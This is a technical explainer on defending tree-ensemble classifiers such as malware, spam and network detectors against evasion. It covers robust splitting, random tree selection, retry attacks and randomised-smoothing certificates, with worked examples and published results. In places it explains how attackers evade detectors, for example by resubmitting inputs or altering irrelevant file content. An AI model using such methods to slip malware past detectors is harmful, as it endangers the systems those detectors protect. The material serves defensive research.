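Training with too small a budget leaves a similar gap. In the digit model trained with ε = 0.3, almost every threshold lies between 0.3 and 0.7, so an attacker who can change pixels by 0.7 can cross nearly all of them. Calzavara and colleagues found that Treant forests held up well even when the attacker's budget was much larger in testing than in training. But they changed only the total budget, so the attacker's rules and their costs still matched those assumed in training.

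Those costs are guesses, since Calzavara and colleagues chose the rules after exploring each dataset, not from evidence about real attackers. With a budget of 120 and a cost of 100, a person can overstate their working week by four hours. If the true cost were 20, they could apply the rule six times and overstate it by 24 hours, so many more training points could be moved across a threshold. Cost-aware trees also depend on an expert's estimates, and their certificates are only as reliable as those estimates.

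Training against a larger budget ε tends to lower clean accuracy. On cod-rna, the four-case method lowered XGBoost's clean accuracy by 8.5 percentage points at ε = 0.2 in its original test, and by about 7 points at ε = 0.025 in Andriushchenko and Hein's test. Their own method lost 3.5 points at the smaller budget. The 2025 comparison found almost no loss, but most of its budgets were very small.

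Results for single trees don't fully predict results for forests. Robust splitting prepares each tree for an attacker who targets that tree alone, whereas a real attacker must fool most of the forest with one change. The trees may lose accuracy by guarding against attacks that could never succeed against the whole forest. On the other hand, training considers only a few random features at each node, and if all of them are fragile, the tree has to make a fragile split or stop growing. Calzavara et al. proposed making each new tree account for the forest's existing weaknesses, but left this to future work. Still, robust splitting made most of the forests that Chen et al. and Gerlach et al. tested with exact search more robust.

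Robust splitting would be worth trying on the malware forest that lost 41 points of accuracy to FGSM. The attack used an L∞ budget of 0.15 standard deviations, which the owner could use directly as GROOT's ε. Exact search would then give a lower bound on the forest's accuracy under any surrogate attack of that size. But the original forest separated its classes poorly even without an attack, so robust splits might reduce its clean accuracy more than they did for the forests in these comparisons.

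## Does choosing the trees at random for each query stop the attack?

A forest grown with robust splits still gives the same answer whenever it receives the same input, so an attacker who finds one evasion can reuse it. *Randomised prediction* draws a new set of trees to decide each query, which makes an evasion less reliable but doesn't stop the attack. It also lets through some inputs that the full forest would always catch. If one tree decides each query in the three-tree forest, the evading input passes two times in three instead of always. An attacker who sends it three times has a 96% chance of getting at least one copy through.

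### Randomness in training and at prediction

Random Forests use randomness in training, but the trees are fixed afterward, so the forest is a deterministic function that a surrogate can learn to imitate.

Randomness in training gives some protection if the owner grows a new forest from time to time. *Don't Explain Noise* (2022) analyses the effect for counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what change to their data would have altered a decision. Finding such a change is mathematically the same problem as finding an evasion. Given the training data, each tree is an independent random draw, so the number of trees that vote for a class follows a binomial distribution. If a newly grown tree has a 55% chance of misclassifying an altered input, about 84% of new forests with 101 trees will misclassify it. At 60%, about 98% will. Regrowing the forest defeats some attacks that stop just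 past the decision boundary, but few that use the whole perturbation budget to go further.

### A pool of dissimilar trees

In *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, Yang and Chen (2018) added randomness at prediction time. They first counted how many of the 100 trees in an ordinary forest used each of the 57 features in Spambase, a collection of emails described mainly by the frequency of certain words and symbols. Nine features appeared in at least 80% of the trees, and 22 appeared in at least half. A spammer who altered a few commonly used features could therefore affect most of the votes. Drawing trees at random from such a forest would help little, because nearly every draw would depend on the same features.

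Their method first makes the trees less alike and then draws from them.

1. Train an ordinary forest and measure how vulnerable each feature is. For a node n that splits on the feature, the *differential ratio* is d = |p(left) − p(right)| · |n|/|T|. Here p is the share of malicious training examples in each branch, and |n|/|T| is the share of all training examples that reach the node. The algorithm takes the feature's highest ratio in each tree and averages these over the forest.
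2. Give the feature a weight of e^(−r·d/c), where c is the cost of altering it and r sets how much robustness matters. With r = 1.5 and c = 1, a feature with a ratio of 0.53 gets a weight of 0.45, and one with a ratio of 0.01 gets 0.98. Train a second forest, multiplying each split's score by its feature's weight.
3. Link every two trees that share features, with a stronger link if the shared features are more vulnerable. Divide the trees into s clusters with few links between them.
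4. For each query, draw q trees at random from every cluster and let them vote.

The differential ratio is high when a split separates the classes sharply, because moving an example to the other branch is likely to change its label. A node that receives 1,100 of 2,000 emails and sends them to branches with 10% and 90% spam has a ratio of (0.9 − 0.1) × 1,100/2,000 = 0.44. Features with high ratios are often also the most informative, so a large r reduces accuracy.

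### How many features the attacker must change

Yang and Chen also proved a lower bound on the number of features an attacker must change. A feature's *critical count* is the number of trees in which it lies on a path to a "malicious" leaf, so changing that feature can remove at most that many malicious votes. Suppose M trees vote, ties count as malicious, and no k features have critical counts adding up to more than t. Then an input with at least M/2 + t malicious votes (rounding M/2 up) is still classified as malicious after any change to k features.

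Clustering limits each feature's critical count. If a feature appears in at most l clusters and each cluster supplies q trees, its count can't exceed lq. Suppose there are ten clusters, each supplies five trees, and no feature appears in more than one cluster. Then 50 trees vote, and each altered feature can flip at most five votes. An email with 50 malicious votes has at least 25 left after five alterations, so the spammer must alter at least six features. But if the most popular feature appears in all ten clusters, the bound for that feature is 50, which doesn't rule out a single alteration flipping every vote.

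The bound limits the number of features that change but not the size of each change. It is therefore useful against a spammer who edits a few words, but it does not protect against FGSM with an L∞ budget, which usually changes every feature.

### The spam and network results

To test the method, Yang and Chen simulated an attacker who probes the target directly. The attacker takes a malicious example and replaces randomly chosen features, one at a time, with their average values among benign examples, until the target accepts the result. After doing this for 50 examples, the attacker ranks the features by how often each was the last one replaced, then changes the features of new examples in that order.

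The first dataset was Spambase, which has 4,601 emails. The second was a sample of 45,390 network connections recorded by Kyoto University, each described by 14 features. The full method drew 50 trees for each email and 25 for each connection.

| Measure | Ordinary forest | Weighted, clustered and random |
|---|---|---|
| Spam that evades with up to 4 altered features | 64% | 35% |
| Network attacks that evade with up to 3 altered features | 95% | 55% |
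| Average features altered to evade, spam | 4.1 | 8.9 |
| Average features altered to evade, network | 2.8 | 4.0 |

The detection rate on unaltered attacks stayed close to the ordinary forest's, and false positives stayed below 10% for every method.

The random draw explains only part of the defense's robustness. Yang and Chen also tested the weighted forest with every tree voting on every query, and it was usually the second most robust method. On the network data, the attacker had to alter about as many features with the draw as without it, probably because 14 features are too few to produce clusters with little in common. On the spam data, the draw and the clustering together did add robustness.

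Random answers may also have confused this attacker. When the target accepts a probe, the attacker credits the last feature changed, although the random choice of trees may be the cause. Repeating each probe several times would give a more reliable ranking. Yang and Chen did not report testing an attacker who repeats probes, resubmits an unchanged email, or trains a neural surrogate.

### One tree per query

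In this example, the three-tree forest answers each query with one tree, chosen with equal probability. The table shows how often the best attack on the malicious input (0.55, 0.58, 0.90) succeeds under three L∞ budgets.

| Budget ε | Trees fooled | Full vote | One random tree, one try | One random tree, three tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 1 | never | 1/3 | 19/27 (70%) |
| 0.10 | 2 | always | 2/3 | 26/27 (96%) |
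| 0.40 | 3 | always | always | always |

The three-try figures come from the chance that all three tries fail. When two trees are fooled, each try fails with probability 1/3, so all three fail with probability (1/3)³ = 1/27.

At ε = 0.07, choosing the trees at random makes the model easier to evade. The full vote is certified robust at that budget, but under the random draw, an attacker who flips only the first tree succeeds one time in three.

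Choosing at random also loses much of the accuracy that voting provides. In Breiman's letter-recognition experiment, letting one tree decide would have lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points, even without an attack.

Drawing more trees for each query makes the result closer to the full forest's vote. If an altered input fools 60% of a large forest's trees, a random set of 25 trees accepts it about 85% of the time. If it fools 40%, the full vote always rejects it, but the random set accepts it about 15% of the time. An attacker who submits that second input ten times, with a new random set each time, has about an 81% chance of getting it accepted at least once.

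*A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) randomises the answer rather than the trees. If the ensemble's score for "malicious" is 0.8, the model answers "malicious" with probability 0.8 and "legitimate" otherwise. When the score is the share of trees voting "malicious", each answer is as likely as it would be if the model picked one tree at random and returned its vote.

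### Attackers who try again

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) generalised the retry calculation. If a random model classifies an input correctly with probability p, it does so N times in a row with probability pᴺ. The paper compared this with a model that makes the random draw once and keeps it, which has the same average accuracy on the first try but doesn't change its answer when the input is repeated.

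If the owner of the three-tree forest picks one tree at random and uses it for every query, the evading input has a 2/3 chance of fooling it, and resubmitting the input doesn't improve that chance. If the owner draws a new tree for each query, the probability that at least one of three tries succeeds is 26/27. But an attacker who fools the fixed tree can repeat the success every time.

The owner could stop simple resubmission by choosing the trees with a secret function of the input, so that identical files always get the same trees. But an attacker could still get a new draw of trees by changing something irrelevant in the file.

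Retries matter more when a failed attempt has few consequences for the attacker. Yang and Chen cite research by Huang and colleagues showing that malware authors upload programs to public scanning sites and keep modifying them until the scanners miss them. But if a bank blocks a stolen card after one suspicious payment, the thief can't try again with that card.

Lucas and colleagues also tested whether randomness was what made three image-classifier defences robust. They fixed the random numbers and attacked again with PGD, giving the attacker full access to the models. For a defence that votes over noisy copies of the input, the fixed and random versions were about equally robust once each vote used five or more copies. A second defence's robustness was nearly identical in both versions. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model. Its accuracy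 under attack was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with a single fixed pattern, but cycling through three patterns restored it to 88%. Randomness helped DiffPure, but most of its robustness came from the cleaning step.

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) shows theoretically that if a classifier adds random noise to its input, fixing enough noise draws in advance and taking the majority vote of the resulting predictions gives a deterministic classifier with similar robustness. An ordinary Random Forest already has this form, since training draws its trees at random and fixes them before they vote.

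### What noisy answers do to queries and surrogates

Noise slows down attacks that search by querying the target. When the answers vary by chance, an attacker using a method such as Square Attack can't tell from one query whether a random change to the input helped. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge this benefit, citing a benchmark by Dong and colleagues (2019) in which randomness made query attacks less effective.

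An attacker can average out the randomness by submitting each input many times. It takes about 100 queries to estimate how often the target accepts an input to within ten percentage points, so a search that needed 150 queries against a fixed forest could need 15,000. That may be too many if the owner limits access.

The attacker can also learn more from those averages than from a fixed forest's labels. In the three-tree example, lowering x1 by 0.1 flips one vote, but the full forest still returns "malicious". With one random tree per query, the same change raises the acceptance rate from 0 to 1/3, so the attacker learns that it moved the input closer to evasion. Random selection leaks this extra information only if the forest normally returns labels alone, since an attacker who sees vote shares already has it.

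Training a surrogate averages the answers over many inputs, so the attacker doesn't need to repeat queries on each one. If the owner picks one tree at random per query, a network trained on the answers with squared error or log loss fits best when it outputs the average answer, which here is the share of trees voting "malicious". The surrogate in the first worked attack is a smoothed version of this average, so FGSM produces the same altered input as before, which fools two of the three trees.

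The attacker may need more training data to fit a surrogate to the noisy answers. However, the answers vary only where the trees disagree, so most of the training data may have little noise. Surrogates trained on separate data with ordinary labels, like those of Demontis and colleagues, have none of this noise in their training data.

### An attacker with one try

A transfer attack can do all its computation on the surrogate and send the target a single input. The retry problem and the slower search then don't matter, and the attack's success depends on how many of the trees misclassify the altered input.

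A fixed majority vote fails on every input for which more than half the trees are fooled. With one tree chosen at random for each query, the expected failure rate is the average share of trees fooled. If an attack fools 60% of the trees on half the inputs and 20% on the rest, the fixed vote fails on 50% of the inputs and the random tree on 40%, on average. If the shares are 90% and 40%, the fixed vote still fails on 50%, but the random tree fails on 65%. An owner can compare the two without building the defence by recording the vote shares on a batch of attacked inputs. The published success rate for the malware forest isn't enough, because it is based only on which side won each vote.

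When there are two classes, however, a suitably weighted fixed ensemble is a better option than either. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi et al., 2023) proves that for every random ensemble, some fixed weighted ensemble does at least as well against the worst attack.

Let s(x′) be the probability that the random model classifies the attacked input x′ as malicious. If x′ is malicious, the model errs with probability 1 − s(x′). Consider a fixed rule that raises an alarm whenever s(x′) exceeds a threshold t. If t is chosen uniformly between 0 and 1, the rule also misses x′ with probability 1 − s(x′). If x′ is benign, both error probabilities are s(x′). The random model's error rate is therefore the average of the fixed rules' error rates, so at least one fixed rule has an error rate no higher than the random model's.

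When a randomly chosen tree answers each query, s is the share of trees that vote "malicious", and the fixed rules are the ordinary forest with different alarm thresholds. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues assume an attacker who fully knows the model, but the same averaging works for a transfer attack, as long as the attacker sends the same inputs to both models.

The best threshold may not be one half, and the owner has to find it using attacked inputs. The theorem covers the average error rate over repeated draws, so it doesn't account for the further advantage an attacker gains by retrying.

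### More than two classes

The threshold argument fails with three or more classes. Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) constructed data distributions for which a randomized classifier has a much lower error rate under attack than the best fixed one (*Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*).

For example, suppose there are three equally common inputs, one from each of three classes, and the attacker can move any two of them to a shared point, with a different point for each pair. A fixed classifier must give each shared point one label, so at least one input in every pair is vulnerable. At most one of the three inputs can then be safe, so the error rate under attack is at least 2/3. A random classifier can choose between the pair's two correct labels with equal probability at each shared point, so each input is misclassified only half the time, whichever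 shared point the attacker uses.

Network detectors with many attack classes could in principle benefit in this way, but a detector that only separates malicious from benign traffic has just two classes. Heredia and colleagues also identify three conditions that the data must meet before randomness can help.

*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) shows that the best random classifier can also beat the best fixed one in *strategic classification*, where people change their own features to get a favourable decision. It shows too that a good random classifier can be learned from a finite amount of data. People in that setting aren't trying to cause as many errors as possible, so the result doesn't carry over directly to evasion.

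### When a mixture beats its best member

Published results on random ensembles often compare the mixture with its best single member, which is an easier standard than the best fixed vote. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give the exact condition. For each input, let V be the probability of drawing a classifier that the attacker could fool with some change within the budget. Let W be the largest probability of drawing a classifier that one single change fools. They call V − W the *matching penny gap*, after a game in which a player wins by being hard to predict. The mixture's error rate under attack is

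average error rate of its members − average gap.

The mixture beats its best member only if the average gap is larger than the difference between the members' average error rate and the best member's.

Trees A and B from the earlier example of a pessimistic certificate have such a gap. At x1 = 0.55, with a budget of 0.1, the attacker can fool A by lowering x1 or B by raising it, but no single change fools both. Each tree alone always fails on this input, while a random choice between them fails half the time, so the gap is 1/2. In the three-tree forest with the same budget, one change fools both vulnerable trees, so V and W are both 2/3 and the gap is zero.

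Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out the case of two classifiers in full. Let η₁ and η₂ be their error rates under attack, and let P be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either one but not both with the same change. Randomness helps only if P exceeds the difference between η₁ and η₂. In that case, drawing each classifier with probability 1/2 is best and gives an error rate of ½(η₁ + η₂ − P). For example, if two classifiers each fail on 50% of attacked inputs and P = 20%, choosing between them at random gives an error rate of 40%.

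They note that P is hard to make large because attacks transfer between models. Trees in an ordinary forest learn from overlapping data and often share features, so a change that fools one is likely to fool others.

### A random defence that failed

*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) made the strongest early argument for random mixtures. It treats attack and defence as a game and proves that a random mixture can outperform any fixed classifier. The attacker in this game is penalised for altering inputs, so the result doesn't contradict the later theorem about fixed ensembles. The paper also shows that an attack designed to work on any classifier is weaker than one designed for a particular target. Surrogate attacks fall somewhere between the two because the surrogate imitates a particular target imperfectly.

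Pinot and colleagues then built a mixture of two neural networks, using standard adversarial training for the first and training the second on attacks against the first. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the mixture kept 55% accuracy under PGD, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. The attack was adaptive because it used the gradient of the mixture's average loss.

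Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that this attack was too weak. Following the average can lead to an input that fools neither network, even when one of them is easy to fool. Their replacement, ARC, goes through the networks one at a time. For each, it adjusts the current change to the input towards that network's nearest decision boundary, and keeps the adjustment if the mixture's expected accuracy doesn't rise. In their test of the two-network defence, the mixture's accuracy was 61.1% under PGD but only 40.7% under ARC. The mixture's first network, which was adversarially trained, scored 45.7% under PGD on its own, so the mixture was less robust than that network alone.

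The two-classifier formula explains the failure. Almost any attack could fool the second network, so η₂ was close to 1. P would have had to exceed about 0.46 for randomization to help, but it can never exceed η₁, which was about 0.54.

Because of the same weakness, an owner who tests a randomised forest only through a surrogate can overestimate its robustness. In the example with trees A and B, a surrogate that has learned their smoothed average has a gradient of exactly zero at x1 = 0.55, because the two slopes cancel. FGSM therefore leaves the input unchanged and the random pair looks robust, even though lowering x1 by 0.1 would evade it half the time.

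Dbouk and Shanbhag later trained better mixtures by having each new network learn from attacks on the whole mixture. Against ARC on CIFAR-10, a mixture of four networks kept 52.1% accuracy, compared with 48.7% for one network. A fixed ensemble of four also scored about 52.1%, so the gain came from having several good networks. Random selection saved computation, because only one network had to run for each query. This saving matters less for a forest, since individual trees take little computation.

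For trees, the owner can avoid both PGD and ARC by adapting exact evasion search. The solver looks for the change within the budget that fools the largest share of trees, instead of the smallest change that flips the majority. That share is the highest possible success rate for a single try against one random tree, whatever surrogate the attacker uses. For the malicious input in the three-tree forest, the best change fools one tree at ε = 0.07 and two at ε = 0.1. The search can be slow. *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles* (2020) studies a related problem in which the attacker, not the defender, chooses at random, drawing from several possible changes to fool a set of classifiers. It proves that this problem is NP-hard and cites this as a reason to use solvers, both to find the best random attack and to prove that the set withstands any such attack.

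## Does averaging over noisy copies of the input give a guarantee?

*Randomised smoothing* keeps the model fixed, unlike drawing trees at random, and adds random noise to many copies of the input. It runs the model on each copy and returns the most common class. This gives a certificate for any model, including a Random Forest. In the three-tree forest, the malicious input is guaranteed to keep its class under any L2 change up to 0.15, compared with about 0.094 without smoothing. The certificate is much weaker against an attacker who changes many features at once, and computing it exactly is practical only for some simple ensembles.

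### The smoothing theorem

Let f be any classifier. The smoothed classifier g adds independent normal noise η, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, to every feature and returns the most probable answer:

g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + η) = c).

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if one class wins with probability at least p, and p is above 1/2, then g returns that class for every altered input x + δ with

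‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Φ⁻¹(p) is 0 at p = 0.5, about 1 at p = 0.84 and about 2 at p = 0.977.

The theorem works because the attacker moves the whole cloud of noisy copies when moving the input. If the move is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so most of the copies that used to vote "malicious" are still likely to occur. The attacker gains most when f has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. In that case, the probability of "malicious" after the move is

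Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

which stays above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). No other classifier with the same p loses more, so the bound holds for all of them. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone.

A tree with one split has this flat boundary, so smoothing it does not help. With x1 = 0.55 and σ = 0.1, the first tree in the example forest votes "malicious" on 69% of noisy copies, and the certified radius is 0.05, which is the distance from x1 to the tree's threshold. Smoothing helps a forest because its boundary has corners where the splits of several trees meet.

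### The three-tree forest under noise

The malicious input (0.55, 0.58, 0.90) lies 0.05, 0.08 and 0.40 above the three thresholds. With σ = 0.1, the trees vote "malicious" on 69%, 79% and almost 100% of the noisy copies. The forest therefore answers "benign" only when the first two trees both do, and

p ≈ 1 − 0.31 × 0.21 ≈ 0.93.

Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.51, so the certified L2 radius is about 0.15.

The evasion from the first worked attack, (0.45, 0.48, 0.90), is 0.141 away, so the smoothed forest must still classify it as malicious. It does, with a probability of 0.60. The smallest L2 change that evades the smoothed forest is about 0.17, slightly more than the certified radius, because the forest isn't the theorem's worst case. In L∞, the smallest successful change rises from 0.08 to just over 0.12.

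Averaging over noisy copies changes the decision boundary, which can cause new false alarms. The plain forest classifies (0.47, 0.47, 0.90) as benign because two of its trees vote that way. A noisy copy is classified as benign only if both of those trees vote "benign" on it, which happens only 38% of the time. The smoothed forest therefore flags the file, even if it is harmless.

Smoothing can also let malware through. The plain forest flags the malicious file (0.53, 0.53, 0.10), but the smoothed forest needs both of the first two trees to vote "malicious" on the same copy. That also happens only 38% of the time, so the file passes.

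More noise increases both the radius and the distortion. Raising σ to 0.3 lowers p for the original input to 0.78, yet the certified radius grows to 0.24. But the forest misses a malicious file at (0.60, 0.60, 0.10) that it caught with σ = 0.1.

### Certificates for other norms

Uniform noise gives a certificate in L1. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, showed that if the noise on each feature is spread evenly between −λ and λ, the certified L1 radius is

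2λ(p − ½).

The noisy copies now fill a box with sides of length 2λ. Moving the input by r along one feature leaves a fraction r/(2λ) of the old box outside the new one, so p can fall by at most that much. Spreading the same L1 change over several features leaves a smaller fraction outside. The radius cannot exceed λ, even if every copy votes the same way.

With λ = 0.2, about 89% of the copies of the example input are classified as malicious, which certifies an L1 radius of 0.155. An attacker can evade the plain forest with an L1 change of 0.13.

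Most transfer attacks on forests use an L∞ budget, which is a problem for both kinds of noise. Moving each of d features by ε gives an L2 change of ε√d, so an L2 certificate of radius R covers only L∞ changes up to R/√d. In the study by Alevcan and colleagues, FGSM could move all 30 features of a file by 0.15 standard deviations, an L2 change of up to 0.82. With σ = 0.5, covering that attack would require the forest to classify about 95% of a file's noisy copies correctly. That seems hard to achieve for a forest that misclassified 11.8% of the files without noise.

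### How sampling limits the radius

For most models, the owner can't compute p exactly and instead classifies n noisy copies, counts the votes, and uses a lower confidence bound on p in the formula. Even when all n copies agree, p could be slightly below 1. The lower bound at 99.9% confidence is then 0.001^(1/n), which caps the radius.

| Noisy copies | Lower bound on p | Largest certifiable L2 radius |
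|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.871 | 1.1σ |
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.8σ |

Each further step up in radius requires about ten times as many copies. The certified radius is smaller when the vote is split. With 50 copies in the three-tree example, the owner would expect about 47 malicious votes, which give a lower bound on p of only 0.76. The certified radius is then 0.07, less than the change that the forest withstands without smoothing.

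A small sample also makes the prediction itself unreliable. The certificate applies to the ideal smoothed forest, which always flags (0.45, 0.48, 0.90). A majority vote over 50 copies misses that input about 6% of the time, so an attacker who submits it ten times, with new noise each time, has about a 45% chance of getting it through at least once. With 1,000 copies the risk is negligible. The standard procedure also abstains when the vote is too close to call, and the owner must then decide what to do with the file.

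### Exact probabilities for decision stumps

*(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) avoids sampling for ensembles of single-split stumps. Its method requires noise that is independent across features.

First, they group the stumps by feature and add up the outputs in each group, because stumps that share a feature always receive the same noisy value. The sum for a feature is a step function of that feature alone, so its possible values and their probabilities follow directly from the noise distribution. The groups use different features, so their outputs are independent.

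They then add one group at a time, using dynamic programming to keep a table of the probability of every possible total. They compute each row from only the row before it. In the three-tree forest with σ = 0.1, each group has one tree and the total is the number of malicious votes.

| Trees counted | 0 votes | 1 vote | 2 votes | 3 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree 1 | 0.309 | 0.691 | – | – |
| Trees 1 and 2 | 0.065 | 0.390 | 0.545 | – |
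| All three | 0.000 | 0.065 | 0.390 | 0.545 |

The method gets the 0.390 in the second row by adding the probabilities of the two ways of reaching one vote, 0.309 × 0.788 and 0.691 × 0.212. Two or more votes make a majority, so p is 0.390 + 0.545 = 0.935.

Real stumps output fractions, so the number of possible totals would grow exponentially with the number of features. Horváth and colleagues therefore round each output to one of about 100 levels. On a digit task with more than 500 stumps, certifying roughly 2,000 images took 1.2 seconds.

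The exact method helps most at large radii. For a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 5s, with σ = 0.5, it certified 65.3% of test images at an L2 radius of 2.0. Sampling 100,000 copies per image certified none at that radius, because it can only certify radii up to about 3.8σ, which is 1.9 here.

### Training stumps for noise

A model trained on clean data can fail badly once noise is added. On breast-cancer data with σ = 1, a smoothed ensemble of ordinarily trained stumps was 26.3% accurate, compared with 100% for stumps trained to account for the noise.

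Horváth and colleagues train each stump on the whole noise distribution. Each training point counts on both sides of a candidate threshold, weighted by the probability that noise puts it there. With σ = 0.1, a point at 0.60 counts as 0.84 of a point above a threshold of 0.50 and 0.16 below it. The algorithm picks the threshold that best separates these weighted points, and each leaf outputs the weighted share of the positive class. This choice maximises the likelihood of the labels under noise.

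They also tested two forms of boosting. One adds stumps to correct the output at the percentile that determines whether a point is certified at the chosen radius. The other combines 20 stump ensembles and, in each round, gives more weight to training points that the latest ensemble can't certify.

The table compares the boosted models with an earlier certified method for stumps, from Wang and colleagues (2020). Features range from 0 to 1. Each pair of numbers is clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy.

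| Task and budget | Ordinary model, clean only | Wang and colleagues | Smoothed stumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, L1 of 1.0 | 99.3% | 98.5% / 64.2% | 100% / 83.9% |
| Breast cancer, L2 of 0.7 | 99.3% | 91.2% / 60.6% | 100% / 82.5% |
| Diabetes, L1 of 0.05 | 74.7% | 72.7% / 68.2% | 77.9% / 72.1% |
| Digits 2 and 6, L2 of 0.8 | 96.0% | 86.3% / 23.0% | 96.3% / 89.6% |
| Shoe images, L2 of 0.4 | 95.0% | 75.5% / 51.5% | 91.0% / 84.5% |

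The gains in certified accuracy are large, but they don't show whether the older method certified fewer inputs because its models were weaker or because its bounds were looser. The breast-cancer results also come from a test set of only about 140 cases.

The choice between smoothing and robust splitting depends mainly on the norm. A digit image has 784 pixels, so an L2 certificate of 0.8 covers an L∞ change of only about 0.03. The boosted trees that Andriushchenko and Hein trained on the same two digits kept 96.2% accuracy against L∞ changes of 0.3, about ten times as large. But an L∞ certificate of 0.3 does not cover an L2 change of 0.8 concentrated on a few pixels. Smoothing covers such a change for 89.6% of the images.

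Results on security data are less encouraging. On Spambase, the email dataset that Yang and Chen used, smoothed stumps were 89.7% accurate on unmodified emails. Certified accuracy was 73.6% at an L2 radius of 0.5 standard deviations and 40.9% at a radius of 1.0. Because the dataset has 57 features, the 0.5 radius covers an L∞ change of only 0.07 standard deviations.

With uniform noise, training sometimes put every split threshold outside the range of the data. Pixels run from 0 to 1, but with λ = 2 all the thresholds were below −1 or above 1.9. After noise, a white pixel can exceed 2 but a black one can't, so a threshold near 2 still separates them some of the time. Without noise, every image falls on the same side of every split, so deploying the underlying ensemble without smoothing would lose its accuracy as well as the guarantee.

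### Numbers and categories together

Adding normal noise to a category such as "employed" makes no sense, so Horváth and colleagues add no noise to categorical features. Instead, for each one, they compute the most that changing its category could shift the ensemble's output in the wrong direction. If the attacker may change two categories, the method adds the two largest shifts, applies the total to the output distribution, and computes p from the result. The certificate then covers an L2 change to the numerical features combined with changes to any two categorical features.

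The table gives results for predicting income from census data with six numerical and eight categorical features. The measure is balanced certified accuracy, which averages the two classes' accuracies, and the L2 radius is in standard deviations.

| Features used, and categories the attacker may change | No numerical change | L2 of 0.5 | L2 of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 74.9% | 42.4% | 14.5% |
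| Both, none changed | 77.5% | 68.1% | 48.7% |
| Both, one changed | 66.0% | 53.9% | 34.3% |
| Both, two changed | 51.4% | 37.5% | 21.5% |

The model is far more robust to changes in the numbers when the attacker can't change the categories. Zaro offered a similar explanation for the network forest that surrogate attacks failed to affect. Once the attacker can change categories, the guarantee loses most of its value. With two categories changed, even if the numbers stay fixed, the certified model barely beats the 50% that a model giving everyone the same answer would score in every cell.

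### Why deep trees are harder

The dynamic program requires independent groups, which deeper trees rarely form. Suppose one tree splits on x1 and x2, and another on x1 and x3. Noise that lowers x1 can change both trees' outputs on the same copy, so the probability of a joint outcome is no longer the product of each tree's separate probability.

Horváth and colleagues show that the method still works if no feature appears in more than one tree. Each leaf corresponds to a range of values for every feature on its path, and the probability of reaching it is the product of the probabilities that each noisy feature falls in its range. The method then treats each tree as a group.

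An ordinary forest breaks this condition badly, because many of its trees use the same features, as in Yang and Chen's spam forest. The owner of such a forest can either sample noisy copies and accept the smaller radius, or replace the forest with an ensemble that satisfies the condition. Horváth and colleagues think the restriction matters little in practice, because earlier work found that deep trees are much more sensitive than stumps to L1 and L2 changes. That depends on the task, because a sum of stumps can't represent an interaction between features, such as a function call that is suspicious only in an unsigned file.

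### Certificates for yes-or-no features

Many malware detectors use yes-or-no features, so it is natural to limit an attacker by the number of features they can change. Lee and colleagues smooth such inputs by keeping each feature's value with probability α and flipping it with probability 1 − α.

Their certificate asks how much any classifier with the observed p could lose if the attacker changed r features. With α = 0.8 and r = 1, only two cases matter. The noise gives the changed feature its original value with probability 0.8 before the attack and 0.2 after it. It gives the opposite value with probability 0.2 before and 0.8 after. In the worst case, the correct votes are concentrated on copies with the original value, which become four times rarer. If p = 0.9, those copies account for 0.8 of the correct votes, and the remaining 0.1 come from copies with the opposite value. After the attack,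 the correct class still wins with probability at least

0.8 × ¼ + 0.1 × 4 = 0.6,

so the prediction holds. The same calculation shows that one changed feature is safe whenever p exceeds 0.875. For two changed features, p must exceed 0.969. These thresholds rise quickly towards 1, so the certificate suits an attacker who can change only a few features. It would offer little against MalGAN, which can add any number of function calls to a program.

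This bound holds for every possible classifier. Lee and colleagues improve on it for a single decision tree that uses each feature at most once. They compute p exactly by working up from the leaves. At each node, the probability of "malicious" is α times the value from the branch the input would normally take, plus 1 − α times the value from the other branch. Changing a feature only swaps these two weights at one node. A dynamic program can therefore try every way of dividing r changes between the left and right branches and find the exact worst case.

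They tested this on molecules described by 1,024 yes-or-no features, predicting whether each would inhibit a particular enzyme. In an ordinary tree, changing one feature could always turn a correct prediction into a wrong one made with complete confidence. The smoothed tree was consistently more robust. For this tree, the general bound on the winning probability was too pessimistic by an average of 0.36 for one changed feature and 0.40 for two. But the exact calculation covers a single tree, and a forest whose trees share features would again need sampling.

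### A smoothed malware detector

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, April 2026) applied a form of smoothing to a malware detector built with LightGBM, an implementation of gradient-boosted trees. The detector describes each Windows program by 2,381 features, which the researchers divided into groups of about 50. To make a noisy copy, they set 20% of the groups to zero and added normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to a tenth of the remaining features. They trained the detector on 15 such copies of each malicious program, alongside the originals, and classified each new program by a vote over 50 copies.

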